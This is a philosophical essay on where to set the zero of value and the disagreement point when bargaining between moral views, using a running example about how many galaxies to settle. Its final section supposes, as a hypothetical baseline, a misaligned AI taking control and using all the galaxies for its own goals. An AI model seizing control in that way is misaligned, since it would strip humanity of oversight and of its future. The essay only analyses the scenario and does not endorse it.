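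Halldén's assumption is hard to combine with the hedonist's judgements. The hedonist ranks "somebody is happy" above "there are stones", so the assumption implies that "there are no stones" is better than "nobody is happy". But a hedonist who judges states by the pleasure and pain in them would call both absences neutral.

The empty universe is probably not indifferent in Chisholm and Sosa's sense, because people will think "the universe is empty" worse than its negation if they expect a good future and better if they expect a bad one. It could still be neutral, if it has the same value as an indifferent state such as "there are stones". But we would say so only if we already judged states by the good and bad things in them, which is the assumption the argument for the empty universe started from.

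Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Broome cites, derives a zero from comparisons between propositions and their negations. The zero is the value of a necessarily true proposition, which rules nothing out, so its value is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. If every number of galaxies from 0 to 100 is equally likely to be used, the zero is at 50 galaxies, and it rises if we come to expect heavier use. We can use this zero to judge whether a piece of news is better or worse than we expected, but the theory doesn't make the empty universe the zero.

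Johan Gustafsson argues in *Neither 'Good' in Terms of 'Better' nor 'Better' in Terms of 'Good'* (2014) that all definitions of this kind rule out some reasonable theories of value. Erik Carlson then proposed definitions meant to avoid this problem, and Gustafsson replied in *Still Not 'Good' in Terms of 'Better'* (2016). If Gustafsson is right, the zero has to come from a particular theory of value.

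### Which views supply a zero

Theories that add up goods and bads do supply one. Suppose the value *V* of two separate regions together is always the sum of their values, and let one of the regions be empty. Adding it to region A changes nothing, so

*V*(A) = *V*(A) + *V*(empty),

and *V*(empty) must be 0. We can no longer add a constant *b* to *V*, because the value of two regions together would rise by *b* while the sum of their separate values rose by 2*b*. The unit is still free. Value then works like length, and it makes sense to say that one universe is twice as good as another. This information comes from the theory and not from choices between gambles.

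Some views with diminishing returns also have a zero. Forethought describes views that total the goods and the bads separately, put each total through a function that levels off, and add the results. If the function turns 0 into 0, an empty universe has a value of 0.

Average wellbeing, by contrast, is undefined for an empty universe, because it is zero divided by zero. A supporter of averages can assign the empty universe a value of 0 or 2, and either choice leaves the ranking of all inhabited universes unchanged. Rankings built only from preferences don't supply a zero either, for the reason given in section one.

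Views centred on duties may not rank outcomes at all. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suspects that any plausible duty-based view needs some substitute for "the good", if only to explain why a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion somewhat unhappy people. That seems right, but explaining this comparison requires only a ranking, which doesn't include a zero. Counting broken duties would put the empty universe at zero, but it would also imply that no universe could be better than an empty one, which few people who care about duties believe.

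### A neutral life and a neutral universe

A life can be neutral for the person who lives it without being a neutral addition to the world. In *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, Rabinowicz (2009) suggests setting the zero of wellbeing at the level where a life is exactly as good for the person as never having existed. This leaves open whether the world is better for containing a life slightly above that level.

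On a critical-level view, a life improves the world only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive amount, called the critical level. If that level is 3, a life at 2 is good for the person living it but lowers the value of the world by 1. A universe containing only ten billion such people would be worse than an empty one, although all of them would be glad to be alive. The empty universe still has a value of 0 because it has no lives to add up. Raising the critical level changes which inhabited universes are better than the empty one but does not move the zero.

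High critical levels have an awkward consequence called the sadistic conclusion. With the level at 3, adding ten people at 2 lowers total value by 10, while adding one miserable person at −5 lowers it by only 8, so adding the miserable person is better. Broome sets the level above zero, and Bykvist (2007) argues that he should have set it at the point where a life is neutral for the person. That means accepting that a huge population with barely good lives can be better than a smaller, flourishing one, which Bykvist thinks is the lesser evil.

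Some people find it more natural to treat adding a person as neutral across a range of wellbeing levels. Rabinowicz explains why "neutral" can't mean "equally good" here. If adding someone at wellbeing level 1 and adding the same person at level 3 were both as good as adding nobody, the two additions would be equally good, but the person is better off at level 3. Rabinowicz concludes that a world with such an addition is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the world without it.

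This kind of neutrality can cancel out losses. In world A, Adam has a wellbeing of 3 and Eve has 4. World B lowers Eve to 3 and adds Cain at 3, within the neutral range. Moving from A to B combines a bad change with a neutral one, so B should be worse than A. But in world C, Adam and Eve have 3 and 4, and Cain has only 1. C is worse than B, since Cain gains more than Eve loses in moving from C to B, and C is not worse than A, since adding Cain at 1 is neutral. A therefore can't be better than B. Broome calls such neutrality greedy and gives up the idea of a neutral range, while Rabinowicz defends it.

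When galaxies are being divided, a neutral range means that a settled universe may be neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as an empty one. *Population axiology and the possibility of a fourth category of absolute value* (Gustafsson 2020) adds a category called "undistinguishedness" to good, bad and neutral. A bargaining rule that measures gains over the empty universe has no number for the gain in such cases.

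### Empty, extinct and unused

An empty universe, human extinction and a universe with unused resources can each occur without the others, though people often treat them as the same outcome. Human extinction would leave wild animals on Earth, whose lives may be good or bad. Forethought thinks it very likely that vast numbers of alien civilisations exist elsewhere in the universe, including beyond the part we can observe. If some of them later settled the galaxies humanity might have reached, those galaxies would not stay unused.

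AI systems may also outlive us. Forethought counts the end of humanity as extinction only if no morally valuable successor replaces it. Yet MacAskill treats both human extinction and a takeover by misaligned AI as having roughly zero value. That is a reasonable approximation if the AI's activities contain almost nothing good or bad. But on the non-use view, it makes no difference who uses the resources, so a takeover followed by the settlement of every galaxy would be the worst outcome on the list.

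Resources can also go unused while people flourish. Forethought imagines a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free to live on Earth or beyond it. They might leave nearly every galaxy alone. In the hundred-galaxies example, *x* = 0 means only that the civilisation leaves those hundred galaxies untouched, and it may still be thriving at home.

### Extinction at 0 and the best future at 1

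*No Easy Eutopia* uses extinction as the zero of a scale for measuring futures. It assigns 1 to a best feasible future, meaning any future at least as good as one at the 99.99th percentile of a well-informed probability distribution. Gambles determine the other values, as with the drinks in section one, so a future worth 0.3 is as good as a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. A future above 0.5 is "mostly great", and one above 0.9 is "near-best".

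Forethought stipulates this scale and doesn't argue that extinction is neutral in itself. A low score also doesn't mean that a future is nearly neutral in the everyday sense. A commenter in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best as barren, since our own world with all its pain removed might score about that low.

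In a footnote, MacAskill notes that setting the values of two outcomes fixes the scale if one is strictly better than the other. Extinction, set at 0, therefore has to be worse than the best feasible future, which is the one at the 99.99th percentile and is set at 1. Suppose someone ranks extinction above everything else, perhaps because they want the galaxies left alone and expect any surviving civilisation to use some of them. If extinction has a probability above 0.01%, it is also the future at the 99.99th percentile, so it would need a value of both 0 and 1.

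The scale exists but gives strange results if extinction is close to the best outcome but not equal to it. Suppose that, on a modified non-use view, human survival is worth 1 and each galaxy used subtracts 1. Extinction with every galaxy untouched is worth 0, and the best future, in which humanity survives and uses no galaxies, is worth 1. Survival using all hundred galaxies is worth −99. On the expansionist view, using all hundred galaxies is worth 1 after rescaling, so each galaxy adds only 0.01. If we add the two scales, a galaxy counts a hundred times as much on the modified non-use view, and we would need more than 99% confidence in the expansionist view before the sum favoured using any. If survival were worth only 0.1 before rescaling, the factor would be a thousand.

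The cause is the choice of unit, since a shared zero cancels out when options are compared by their summed values. Forethought calls the choice of 0 and 1 "entirely arbitrary" for combining moral views, and illustrates its effect with three utilitarian views given equal credence. The common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views, for an average of 0.533. A guarantee of this utopia is therefore as good as a 53% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise.

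One of the bounded views has no lower bound and assigns −10,000 to the worst feasible future. If we keep extinction at 0 and scale all three views so that the worst future is equally far below it, we have to divide that view's values by 10,000. Averaged across the three views, the utopia is then worth about 0.27 and the best future about 0.67, so the utopia is only as good as a 40% chance of the best future with extinction otherwise.

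Forethought rejects scales fixed by extinction and the best feasible future because they depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Anyone using such a scale would have had to cut the weight of the unbounded view by a similar factor when considering options of known size. This seems a decisive objection to using the scale to combine moral views, though not to using it to describe how good a future is on one view.

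### The veto at *d* = (0, 0)

If the untouched universe is the disagreement point for the two original views, whose utilities are *x* and −*x*, then *d* = (0, 0), because both views assign it 0. Section two showed that Nash's rule returns any baseline the two views share, so every galaxy stays untouched.

The weights make no difference, because there is no surplus to divide. The result would be the same if 99% of people held the expansionist view. A lottery doesn't help either, because even a 1% chance of using all hundred galaxies has an expected utility of −1 on the non-use view. Any rule that requires each party to do at least as well as the baseline therefore gives people who hold the non-use view a veto.

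The veto depends on the reason for opposing use. Suppose the non-use view values untouched galaxies for their own sake, so that its utility is 100 − *x*, and that the baseline is a universe without any galaxies. This universe still has utility 0 under both views, so *d* is again (0, 0). But the gains are now *x* and 100 − *x*, the same as when we measure each view's gains from its worst outcome. With a weight of *p* on the expansionist view, the civilisation uses 100*p* galaxies, so equal weights lead to 50 galaxies in use, as in section two. Two people who oppose use for different reasons may vote the same way on every proposal about the galaxies, yet an "empty universe" baseline can give one a veto and the other a proportional share.

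### Why a neutral outcome need not be the fallback

A bargain need not start from the untouched universe, even if that universe is neutral in itself. Nash's disagreement point is a forecast of what happens without an agreement, and for Bill and Jack it was not the zero of their utility scales. The untouched universe would be the right forecast only if the galaxies would be left alone after talks failed, for instance because the failure led to extinction and no successor or aliens used them instead. If the civilisation would use 60 galaxies without an agreement, an agreement to use 50 is a gain on the non-use view, though it is still worse than an untouched universe.

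Someone might still defend the untouched baseline on moral grounds, arguing that nobody should have to accept an outcome that is bad by their own standards. But this principle goes beyond measuring value, because it treats imposing something bad as worse than withholding something equally good. A person with the expansionist view could reply, following Broome, that leaving a galaxy unused is bad in just the sense that using it is good. A natural zero cannot settle this dispute, because both sides could agree on where it is and still disagree about whether withholding a good is easier to justify than imposing a harm.

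When the parties are moral theories in one person's mind, the empty universe does badly on Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's test of whether the results are satisfactory. Someone with 99% confidence in the expansionist view and 1% in the non-use view would have to leave all hundred galaxies alone, as would someone with those confidence levels reversed. The case for the empty universe may still look better here than in real negotiations, because there is no breakdown of talks to forecast.

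## Present arrangements, lotteries and worst outcomes as disagreement points

When nobody can forecast a breakdown of talks, people can still base the baseline on what they already know, such as the available options or what each party holds today. Philosophers of moral uncertainty have studied such baselines closely because they have little else to go on. The moral theories in one person's mind bargain only metaphorically, so their talks cannot fail. In *Wheeling and dealing*, an informal sketch of such internal bargaining, Plant (2022) admits that changing the metaphor can change the outcome and says that such changes need a rationale.

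### Baselines for theories in one mind

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several candidates for the disagreement point. The anti-utopia point gives each theory the lowest utility it assigns to any available option. The random dictator point is a lottery in which each theory's top-ranked option is chosen with a probability equal to the person's credence in that theory. A baseline can also come from outside the moral theories, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

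In the hundred-galaxies example, where the two views have utilities *x* and −*x*, the anti-utopia point is (0, −100). If the expansionist view has weight *p*, the random dictator lottery uses all 100 galaxies with probability *p* and none otherwise. Its expected utility is 100*p* on the expansionist view and −100*p* on the non-use view. Doing nothing uses no galaxies, which gives the baseline (0, 0) that gave the non-use view a veto in section three.

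The non-moral baseline can also give one theory a veto. Suppose someone is 90% confident that eating meat is seriously wrong and 10% confident that it is permissible and very slightly better than eating salad. They like the taste of meat, so eating meat is the baseline. Any chance of salad is then a loss on the permissive theory, so Nash's rule recommends meat despite the person's 90% confidence that eating it is seriously wrong.

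### Two options and the lotteries between them

Suppose there are only two basic options, which two theories rank in opposite orders, and the person can choose either option or any lottery between the two. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that Nash's rule, starting from the anti-utopia point, then selects the random dictator point. In the galaxies example, this gives the proportional result from section three, *x* = 100*p*, so a weight of 0.9 on the expansionist view puts 90 galaxies in use.

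*The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, a set of lecture slides by Greaves, uses the random dictator point as the baseline and notes that with two options Nash's rule always returns it. This is because the point is already on the frontier, so any move away from it is a loss on one of the theories. The rule therefore implies that someone with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and marginally preferable, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong, should eat meat with a probability of 90%. Many people would say that this person should have the salad, since they would lose so little by it. Nash's rule can't take that into account here, because it can't compare the stakes across theories.

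For other baselines, the midpoint formula from section two needs only a weight:

*x* = *dE* + *p*(−*dN* − *dE*).

The rule picks the point a fraction *p* of the way from the expansionist limit to the non-use limit, rather than the halfway point. As before, if the result is out of range, the rule takes the nearest possible number.

The anti-utopia and random dictator baselines can give different results when a good compromise is available. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with three options, worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) to two theories. From the anti-utopia point, (0, 0), Nash's rule picks the middle option for any credence in the first theory between 0.3 and 0.7. At a credence of 0.9, it mixes the first two options, and the mixture is worth 0.9 to the first theory and about 0.23 to the second. From the random dictator baseline, which is then (0.9, 0.1), the values are about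 0.95 and 0.11. The second theory's value falls by about half because the person's credences count twice, in the lottery that sets the baseline and in the exponents of Nash's rule.

Nash's rule also ranks using 50 galaxies as equal to a coin toss between using all 100 and using none, because the two options have the same expected utility on both views. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the rule, and it is one of their reasons for tentatively preferring to maximise expected moral value. People who are inclined to split a charity budget between two causes would not generally be just as happy to toss a coin for the whole budget. If they would not, then either their utilities are not really linear or their intuition in favour of splitting is mistaken, and the rule does not explain the intuition in either case.

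A theory on which every outcome is equally good causes a different problem. Its gain over a lottery of available options is always zero, so the product is zero for every option and the rule gives almost no guidance, even if the person has only a 1% credence in the theory. One could leave such theories out, as negotiators would ignore someone who didn't care about the result. But Greaves takes the problem as a sign that moral uncertainty and bargaining differ in some relevant way.

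### How a 1% theory can win outright

Bargaining seems to protect against fanaticism, where a person lets a theory they think very improbable determine what they do because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Multiplying that theory's utilities by a million doesn't change which option Nash's rule selects. But a sufficiently lopsided baseline can bring the problem back.

Let *a1* be the better option on theory 1 and *a2* the better one on theory 2, with credences *p1* and *p2*. If the person chooses *a2* over *a1*, the outcome is worse by *L* on theory 1 but still better than the baseline by *G*. On theory 2, the same choice is an improvement of *S* over *a1* and of *H* over the baseline. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that Nash's rule selects *a2* with certainty if

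*p2*/*p1* > (*L*/*G*) × (*H*/*S*).

Suppose the person has 99% credence in theory 1, which scores *a1* at 1, *a2* at 0 and the baseline at −1000. Theory 2 has the other 1% and scores *a1* at 0, *a2* at 1 and the baseline at 0. The right-hand side is

(1/1000) × (1/1) = 0.001,

and the left-hand side is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. The condition holds with room to spare, so the person should do what the 1% theory recommends.

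Nash's rule favours *a2* over *a1* because it responds to proportional changes in gains. Switching from *a2* to *a1* would raise theory 1's gain by 0.1%, from 1000 to 1001, but would reduce theory 2's gain from 1 to 0.

The takeover happens gradually as theory 1's baseline moves down. If theory 1 scores the baseline at −*D*, the rule selects *a2* with probability 0.01 × (1 + *D*), up to a maximum of 1. At *D* = 0, the anti-utopia point, the probability is 1%, matching the person's credence. It reaches 50% at *D* = 49 and 100% at *D* = 99. The person's beliefs about the two theories and the options available to them stay the same throughout.

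Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that this is unsurprising in bargaining, where a party that dreads disagreement is in a weak position, but that it will not reassure anyone who objects to fanaticism. They also don't know whether real cases meet the condition, because that depends on how one identifies the baseline. The anti-utopia point never meets it when there are only two options and the credences are unequal in this way, which is a reason to choose that point as the baseline over some disaster that nobody is proposing.

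An improbable theory can also do well if the baseline has a high value on that theory. If the baseline were worth 0.8 on theory 2, every acceptable agreement would have to include at least an 80% chance of *a2*.

### Adding an option that nobody wants

The anti-utopia point has its own weakness because it depends on the worst items on the list. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Abdullah, a grant-maker torn between a utilitarian theory on which all sentient creatures matter and one on which only humans do. He has received three applications. Cash transfers to poor communities are worth 10 on both theories. Leaflets promoting veganism are worth 20 on the all-species theory and 0 on the humans-only theory. Eradicating a disease that harms people and some animals is worth 15 and 9 respectively.

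A fourth application then arrives, for migraine research that involves injecting rats with a huge number of randomly chosen chemicals. It is worth −50 on the all-species theory and 0 on the humans-only theory, so it is not a serious option on either.

Suppose Abdullah's credences are equal. With three applications, the anti-utopia point is (10, 0). Disease eradication then has a Nash product of 5 × 9 = 45, cash transfers and leaflets each score 0, and no lottery scores higher than disease eradication. After the fourth application, the anti-utopia point is (−50, 0). Disease eradication now scores 65 × 9 = 585 and cash transfers score 60 × 10 = 600, so Abdullah switches his grant to cash transfers because of a proposal he was never going to fund.

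Greaves and Cotton-Barratt fix this by computing the anti-utopia point from the Pareto frontier only. The rat experiments are worse than cash transfers on both theories, so they are not on the frontier and cannot affect the baseline. A similar fix works for weighted sums if we normalise each theory by its variance or range among the frontier options.

The same thing happens with the cruel option from section two, which was worth 0 on the expansionist view and −300 on the non-use view. Including it moves the anti-utopia point from (0, −100) to (0, −300) and the midpoint to 150, so the civilisation uses all 100 galaxies. Leaving the galaxies untouched is as good as the cruel option on the expansionist view and far better on the non-use view, so the repair excludes the cruel option and brings the answer back to 50 galaxies.

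But the repair works only if nobody wants the terrible option. Suppose filling the galaxies with cruelty were worth 101 on the expansionist view, just above the 100 for ordinary use. It would then be on the frontier, the baseline would again be (0, −300), and the civilisation would use all 100 galaxies without any cruelty. A tiny preference on one side for something the other side finds horrifying would move the result by 50 galaxies. I expect this to be a serious limitation for large decisions about the future, where there are many possible outcomes and some are very bad.

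### A worst state for everyone

The anti-utopia point may not be a possible outcome. In *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, Nakamura and Kaneko (1979) instead assume that a society has an "origin", a specific alternative that is one of the worst states for every individual. They rank social states by the product of individuals' gains from this origin. Everyone would gain from leaving it, so nobody can use it to veto a change.

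No number of galaxies is the worst for both views, so the origin would have to be a specific catastrophe outside the example. The result depends on how bad that catastrophe is on each view. Suppose it is worth −1000 on both views, on scales where the untouched universe is worth 0. The rule then maximises (1000 + *x*)(1000 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 0. If only its value on the non-use view changes, to −1100, the rule selects 50 galaxies, and at −1200 it selects 100.

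These catastrophes are all terrible by anyone's standards, and the differences between them are small compared with how bad they are. Even so, the division can fall anywhere in the whole range of results, depending on which catastrophe is used as the disagreement point. Agreeing that a state is among the worst for everyone therefore isn't enough to fix a division. The parties would also have to agree on how bad it is for each of them, measured in galaxies, and a party could gain by understating how much it fears the catastrophe.

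### Giving each view a share

The disagreement point can be what each party would do with its fair share, rather than the worst outcome. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd considers a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours climate change charities. He finds it intuitive that the donor should divide the money 60–40. If both theories value donations linearly, the anti-utopia and random dictator baselines also lead to this division.

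They stop doing so if one of the theories is averse to risk. Suppose the health theory values a share of *h* per cent at √(*h*/100), so that the first dollars matter most. The random dictator lottery gives it a 60% chance of the whole budget, which is worth 0.6. A guaranteed 36% of the budget would be just as good, since √0.36 = 0.6. Starting from this lottery, Nash's rule gives global health only about half the money. Starting from the anti-utopia point, it gives about 43%. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should lose money for being averse to risk.

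In his own proposal, each theory has an imaginary representative who owns a share of the donor's resources proportional to the donor's credence in that theory. The representatives may spend their shares as they like, or trade. The health representative is guaranteed 60% of the budget without any lottery, and no trade would benefit both sides, so the split stays at 60–40 regardless of either side's attitude to risk.

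Trade matters when the representatives would otherwise undo each other's work. In an example from Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, on which creating anyone is seriously wrong. She could fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or anti-malaria bed nets. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the fractions of her money that go to each, the two theories' utilities are

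10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* and −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*.

If each representative spends half the money on its favourite programme, the effects cancel and both utilities are 0. Spending everything on bed nets gives both a utility of 3, and Nash's rule selects this option. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the unweighted rule, so credence affects the result only through the shares of the money.

Plant suggests that such a deal may fail when one side has far more money, because that side can ignore the other's efforts. With the utilities above, a large imbalance reduces the gains from a deal but does not eliminate them. If the utilitarian representative owns 90% of the money, the baseline is (8, −8), which is much better for the utilitarian than 3. Nash's rule then spends about 78% on fertility and 22% on bed nets, for utilities of about 8.5 and −7.1. Both sides are still better off than if they had spent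 a fifth of the budget cancelling each other out.

The two views about galaxies have no equivalent of bed nets. With equal shares, each side controls 50 galaxies. The expansionists use theirs and the non-use side leaves its own alone, so *d* = (50, −50) and the civilisation uses 50. The non-use side could let the expansionists use one of its galaxies in return for sparing one of theirs, but the civilisation would still use 50.

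When a resource can't be divided, Lloyd gives each representative a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to the credence in its theory. If there are many indivisible units, he holds a separate lottery for each. For example, if a fair coin toss decided whether to use each of 100 galaxies, between 40 and 60 would be used about 96% of the time. Separate lotteries avoid most of the risk of a single toss for everything, and the proportions get closer to the exact shares as the number of units grows.

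The lottery is harder to accept when there is only one choice. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe someone with 10% credence that they should push a man, George, in front of a trolley to save two strangers, and 90% credence that this would be wrong. A lottery would give them a 10% chance of pushing George. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. Their alternative is to do whatever the lottery would most probably select, which spares George but gives the less probable theory no influence over the choice.

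### One decision or several

Any baseline that depends on a list of options also depends on how much we put on the list. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to a charity for homeless people or to one that reduces the risk of extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours the extinction charity. The common-sense theory slightly favours the homeless charity and strongly opposes killing.

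If Jenny treats these as separate problems, Nash's rule requires a coin toss for each. If she treats them as one problem with four options, the rule selects letting two die and giving to the extinction charity. That option is worth 9 on both theories, where possible values range from −10 to 10, while the coin tosses would have been worth 0 on average.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious defect, since nobody can think about every choice in their life at once and any smaller selection seems arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent's options are the plans it can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both matters together, so she should. This seems reasonable for one person, but it is less clear what a civilisation can decide on at one time. Dividing the galaxies separately from everything else may leave the two views with nothing to trade, even though they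 would have had something to trade in a wider negotiation.

### Present holdings

For groups of people, the most obvious baseline is what they already have. Suppose the expansionists are already set to use 80 of the 100 galaxies. Then *d* = (80, −80), and because this outcome is the baseline for both views, Nash's rule selects it, giving *x* = 80. The table compares this baseline with the others. Its last column adds the cruel option, worth 0 and −300.

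| Baseline | Galaxies used, equal weights | Galaxies used, 90% weight on the expansionist view | Galaxies used, equal weights, cruel option added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-utopia point of all options | 50 | 90 | 100 |
| Anti-utopia point of the frontier | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| Random dictator point | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| Own shares | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Present plan to use 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

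Present holdings have advantages as a baseline, starting with the fact that people can observe them and so don't have to agree on a forecast or on how bad a catastrophe would be. Adding strange options to the options being compared doesn't change this baseline. An agreement that leaves everyone with at least what they have is also more likely to last, because nobody can do better by going back to the old arrangement.

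A baseline of present holdings preserves an advantage however it was gained. The expansionists may have their 80 galaxies because they persuaded people, started early or drove others out, and the rule gives them 80 in every case, even if 95% of people now hold the non-use view. Anyone who expects such a rule also has a reason to claim galaxies before the talks begin, which is a mild way of deliberately worsening the other side's fallback.

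It is also unclear what the status quo includes. If nobody has reached the galaxies yet, the present state is *x* = 0, while the present plan is *x* = 80. People with the non-use view will want to measure from the present state, and expansionists from the plan. Neither is necessarily what would happen if talks failed, since expansionists who now plan to use 80 galaxies might go on to use the rest. Someone who defends the status quo as a forecast has to show that it would continue, and someone who defends it as an entitlement has to show that the holdings are legitimate.

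### The date of the bargain

Holdings change, so a baseline set by them depends on when the parties bargain. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought points out that Nash bargaining could give very different results now and later, even if nobody's values change. Many people care a great deal about a few goods that they can soon get enough of, and slightly but steadily about having more beyond that. While they are poor, they can get most of what they want from those few goods, but once they are rich, only the steady preference for more remains, and it is much harder to satisfy.

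The effect can be large. Suppose Ann and Ben divide 100 units. Ben values every unit at 1. Ann values her first unit at 1000, because it makes her life comfortable, and each later unit at 1. Both have nothing when they bargain. If Ann gets *w* units, where *w* is at least 1, the Nash product is (999 + *w*)(100 − *w*). This falls as *w* rises, so Ann gets one unit and Ben gets 99. Her one unit gives her over 90% of the utility she would get from all 100.

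Now suppose Ann acquires her first unit before they bargain. The product of their gains is then (*w* − 1)(100 − *w*), and Ann ends up with 50.5 units. Waiting has raised her share from 1% to just over half, although her preferences and the total are unchanged. Ben should want to bargain early and Ann should want to wait, so they may disagree about when to bargain as strongly as about how to divide the units. Forethought adds that the distribution of power and the likely result of failing to agree can change over time.

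Lloyd faces a version of this problem within a single person. In one of his examples, a person has a 20% chance of receiving 100 extra units of a resource, and the representatives of two theories agree in advance how to spend them. One representative is much more worried about the units being misspent, and makes concessions elsewhere in return for a promise that about 75 of them will go to its theory's preferred use. If the representatives had known for certain that the units were coming, they would have agreed on about 55. Lloyd thinks that a person who does receive the units should spend about 55 that way, because the "dead hand" of past evidence should not govern them. He also sets aside past credences, recalculating each bargain as if the person had always had their present ones.

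Recalculating is sensible for moral theories, since nobody is wronged when a person changes their mind. Between groups of people, it would defeat the purpose of many agreements. The promise in Lloyd's example is a kind of insurance, and insurance is worthless if the parties renegotiate it as soon as the insured event occurs. Groups that bargain over galaxies therefore have to choose a date and keep to the result rather than recalculate later.

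### How strongly real bargainers respond

All of these calculations assume that people make full use of a better fallback. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) tested this assumption experimentally in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* Pairs of people bargained over a sum of money, and each person received a disagreement payoff if the pair failed to agree. The experimenters drew unequal disagreement payoffs at random and changed both the payoffs and the opponents from round to round. Both people knew the size of the sum and both disagreement payoffs.

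The subjects played either a Nash demand game, in which both name the amount they want and get it only if the two demands are compatible, or a related game with unstructured bargaining. In both games, they responded to changes in their own and their opponent's disagreement payoffs only about half as much as theory predicts. The effect appeared in late rounds as well as early ones, so experience didn't remove it, and neither did moderate changes in the stakes.

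With equal weights and linear values, the formula in section two predicts that an extra dollar of disagreement payoff raises a person's share by 50 cents. In the experiment, the increase was about half that, or 25 cents. If a person could secure 40% of the sum alone and their opponent would get nothing, the formula predicts that the person would end up with 70%. At the rate in the experiment, they would get about 60%.

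Anbarci and Feltovich show that standard models in which people maximise their own expected utility can't explain this, even if they allow for risk aversion. A model that allows for mistakes has mixed success at best. A simple model in which people also care about their opponent's payoff explains the main results.

That explanation makes it hard to extend the finding to value systems. People who disagree about how to use galaxies may still care about treating each other fairly, which could reduce the advantage of whoever holds more at the start. But the subjects had a surplus to share, so the stronger side could give up part of its advantage and still gain from the deal. If the expansionists already hold 80 galaxies and no mutual gains are available, moving even to 79 would require them to accept a loss.

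## The default AI-shaped future as the disagreement point

Another candidate for the baseline is the default AI-shaped future, meaning whatever would happen to the cosmos if AI development continued without an agreement among the value systems. If AI development will soon determine who controls the galaxies, what people hold today is a poor guide to what they would have if talks failed. The untouched universe is no better as a forecast, because someone or something would probably use the galaxies.

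In the simplest version, an AI with goals of its own takes control and uses all 100 galaxies for things neither side values. The expansionist view counts only galaxies put to its preferred use, so this future is worth 0 on that view. It is worth −100 on the non-use view. The disagreement point is therefore *d* = (0, −100), and with equal weights the midpoint formula from section two gives *x* = 50.

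These numbers are the same as those of the anti-utopia point. This match was impossible while only the civilisation could use the galaxies, but if an AI could also use them, one outcome can be the worst for both views. Both sides can then gain by avoiding that outcome, even though they disagree completely about what the civilisation itself should do.

### Extinction with and without a successor

Human extinction is too vague to be a baseline. If a pandemic killed everyone and the galaxies stayed untouched, *d* would be (0, 0), and the non-use view would have the veto described in section three. If an AI killed everyone and then used the galaxies, *d* would be (0, −100), and a civilisation that averted this by agreement would use 50.

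The figure of −100 is right only if an AI's use of a galaxy is exactly as bad as human settlement. For someone who objects to settlement only because it might spread suffering, the figure depends on whether the AI's machinery can suffer. If it can't, the AI's future is worth 0 to them, and they have a veto after all. If it suffers twice as much as settlers would, *d* = (0, −200) and the rule selects *x* = 100.

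### Kosoy's proposal

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a baseline of this kind in 2021, in a discussion under a post by Wei Dai. She imagines that people learn to build an aligned AI, one that reliably pursues what its users want, and that it combines the wishes of many users through a bargain in which the disagreement point is everyone dying. She argues that this is the natural choice if the alternative to an aligned AI is one that turns the world into the equivalent of paperclips. The users are the people alive when the AI starts, since the launch needs only their support. Their utility functions already include any concern they have for later generations.

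The baseline guarantees every user an outcome no worse than death. Kosoy hopes each person will get at least a private utopia, as separate from everyone else's as that person likes. Nash's rule might not give this to a notorious person whom millions would like to punish. Kosoy expects the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to do better because it gives everyone the same fraction of their largest possible gain, though enormous differences between those largest gains could still cause problems.

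Dai objects that even private utopias might disappoint someone whose values scale with resources. Dai's rough guess is that these utopias lie midway between paperclips and the best future on a logarithmic scale. If the best future were a trillion times as good as paperclips, the midpoint would be only a millionth as good as the best future. Kosoy replies that hardly anyone is a utilitarian. She wants a solution that is much better than paperclips and good enough that starting an AI race or a war to improve on it wouldn't be worthwhile. But the second condition introduces another baseline, because a powerful party will compare the agreement with what it could win in a race.

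### Bargaining twice

Many people also have wishes about how others live. Kosoy gives the example of a majority who are disgusted by gay sex and want nobody to have it anywhere. Her revised proposal reduces the influence of such wishes by bargaining in two rounds.

Let *x1*, *x2* and so on be the users' complete histories of experience, and let *y* be everything else they care about but can't observe directly. For the first round, the AI replaces user 1's utility function *u1* with

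*D1*(*x1*, *y*) = the maximum of *u1*(*x1*, *x′*, *y*) over all *x′*,

where *x′* stands for the experiences of everyone else. The new function holds the user's own experiences and *y* fixed, and assumes that other people's experiences are whatever this user would like best. The AI does the same for every user and solves the bargaining problem with the new functions, starting from everyone dying. It then works out what the result is worth to each user on their original utility function. Those values become the disagreement point for a second round, which uses the original functions throughout.

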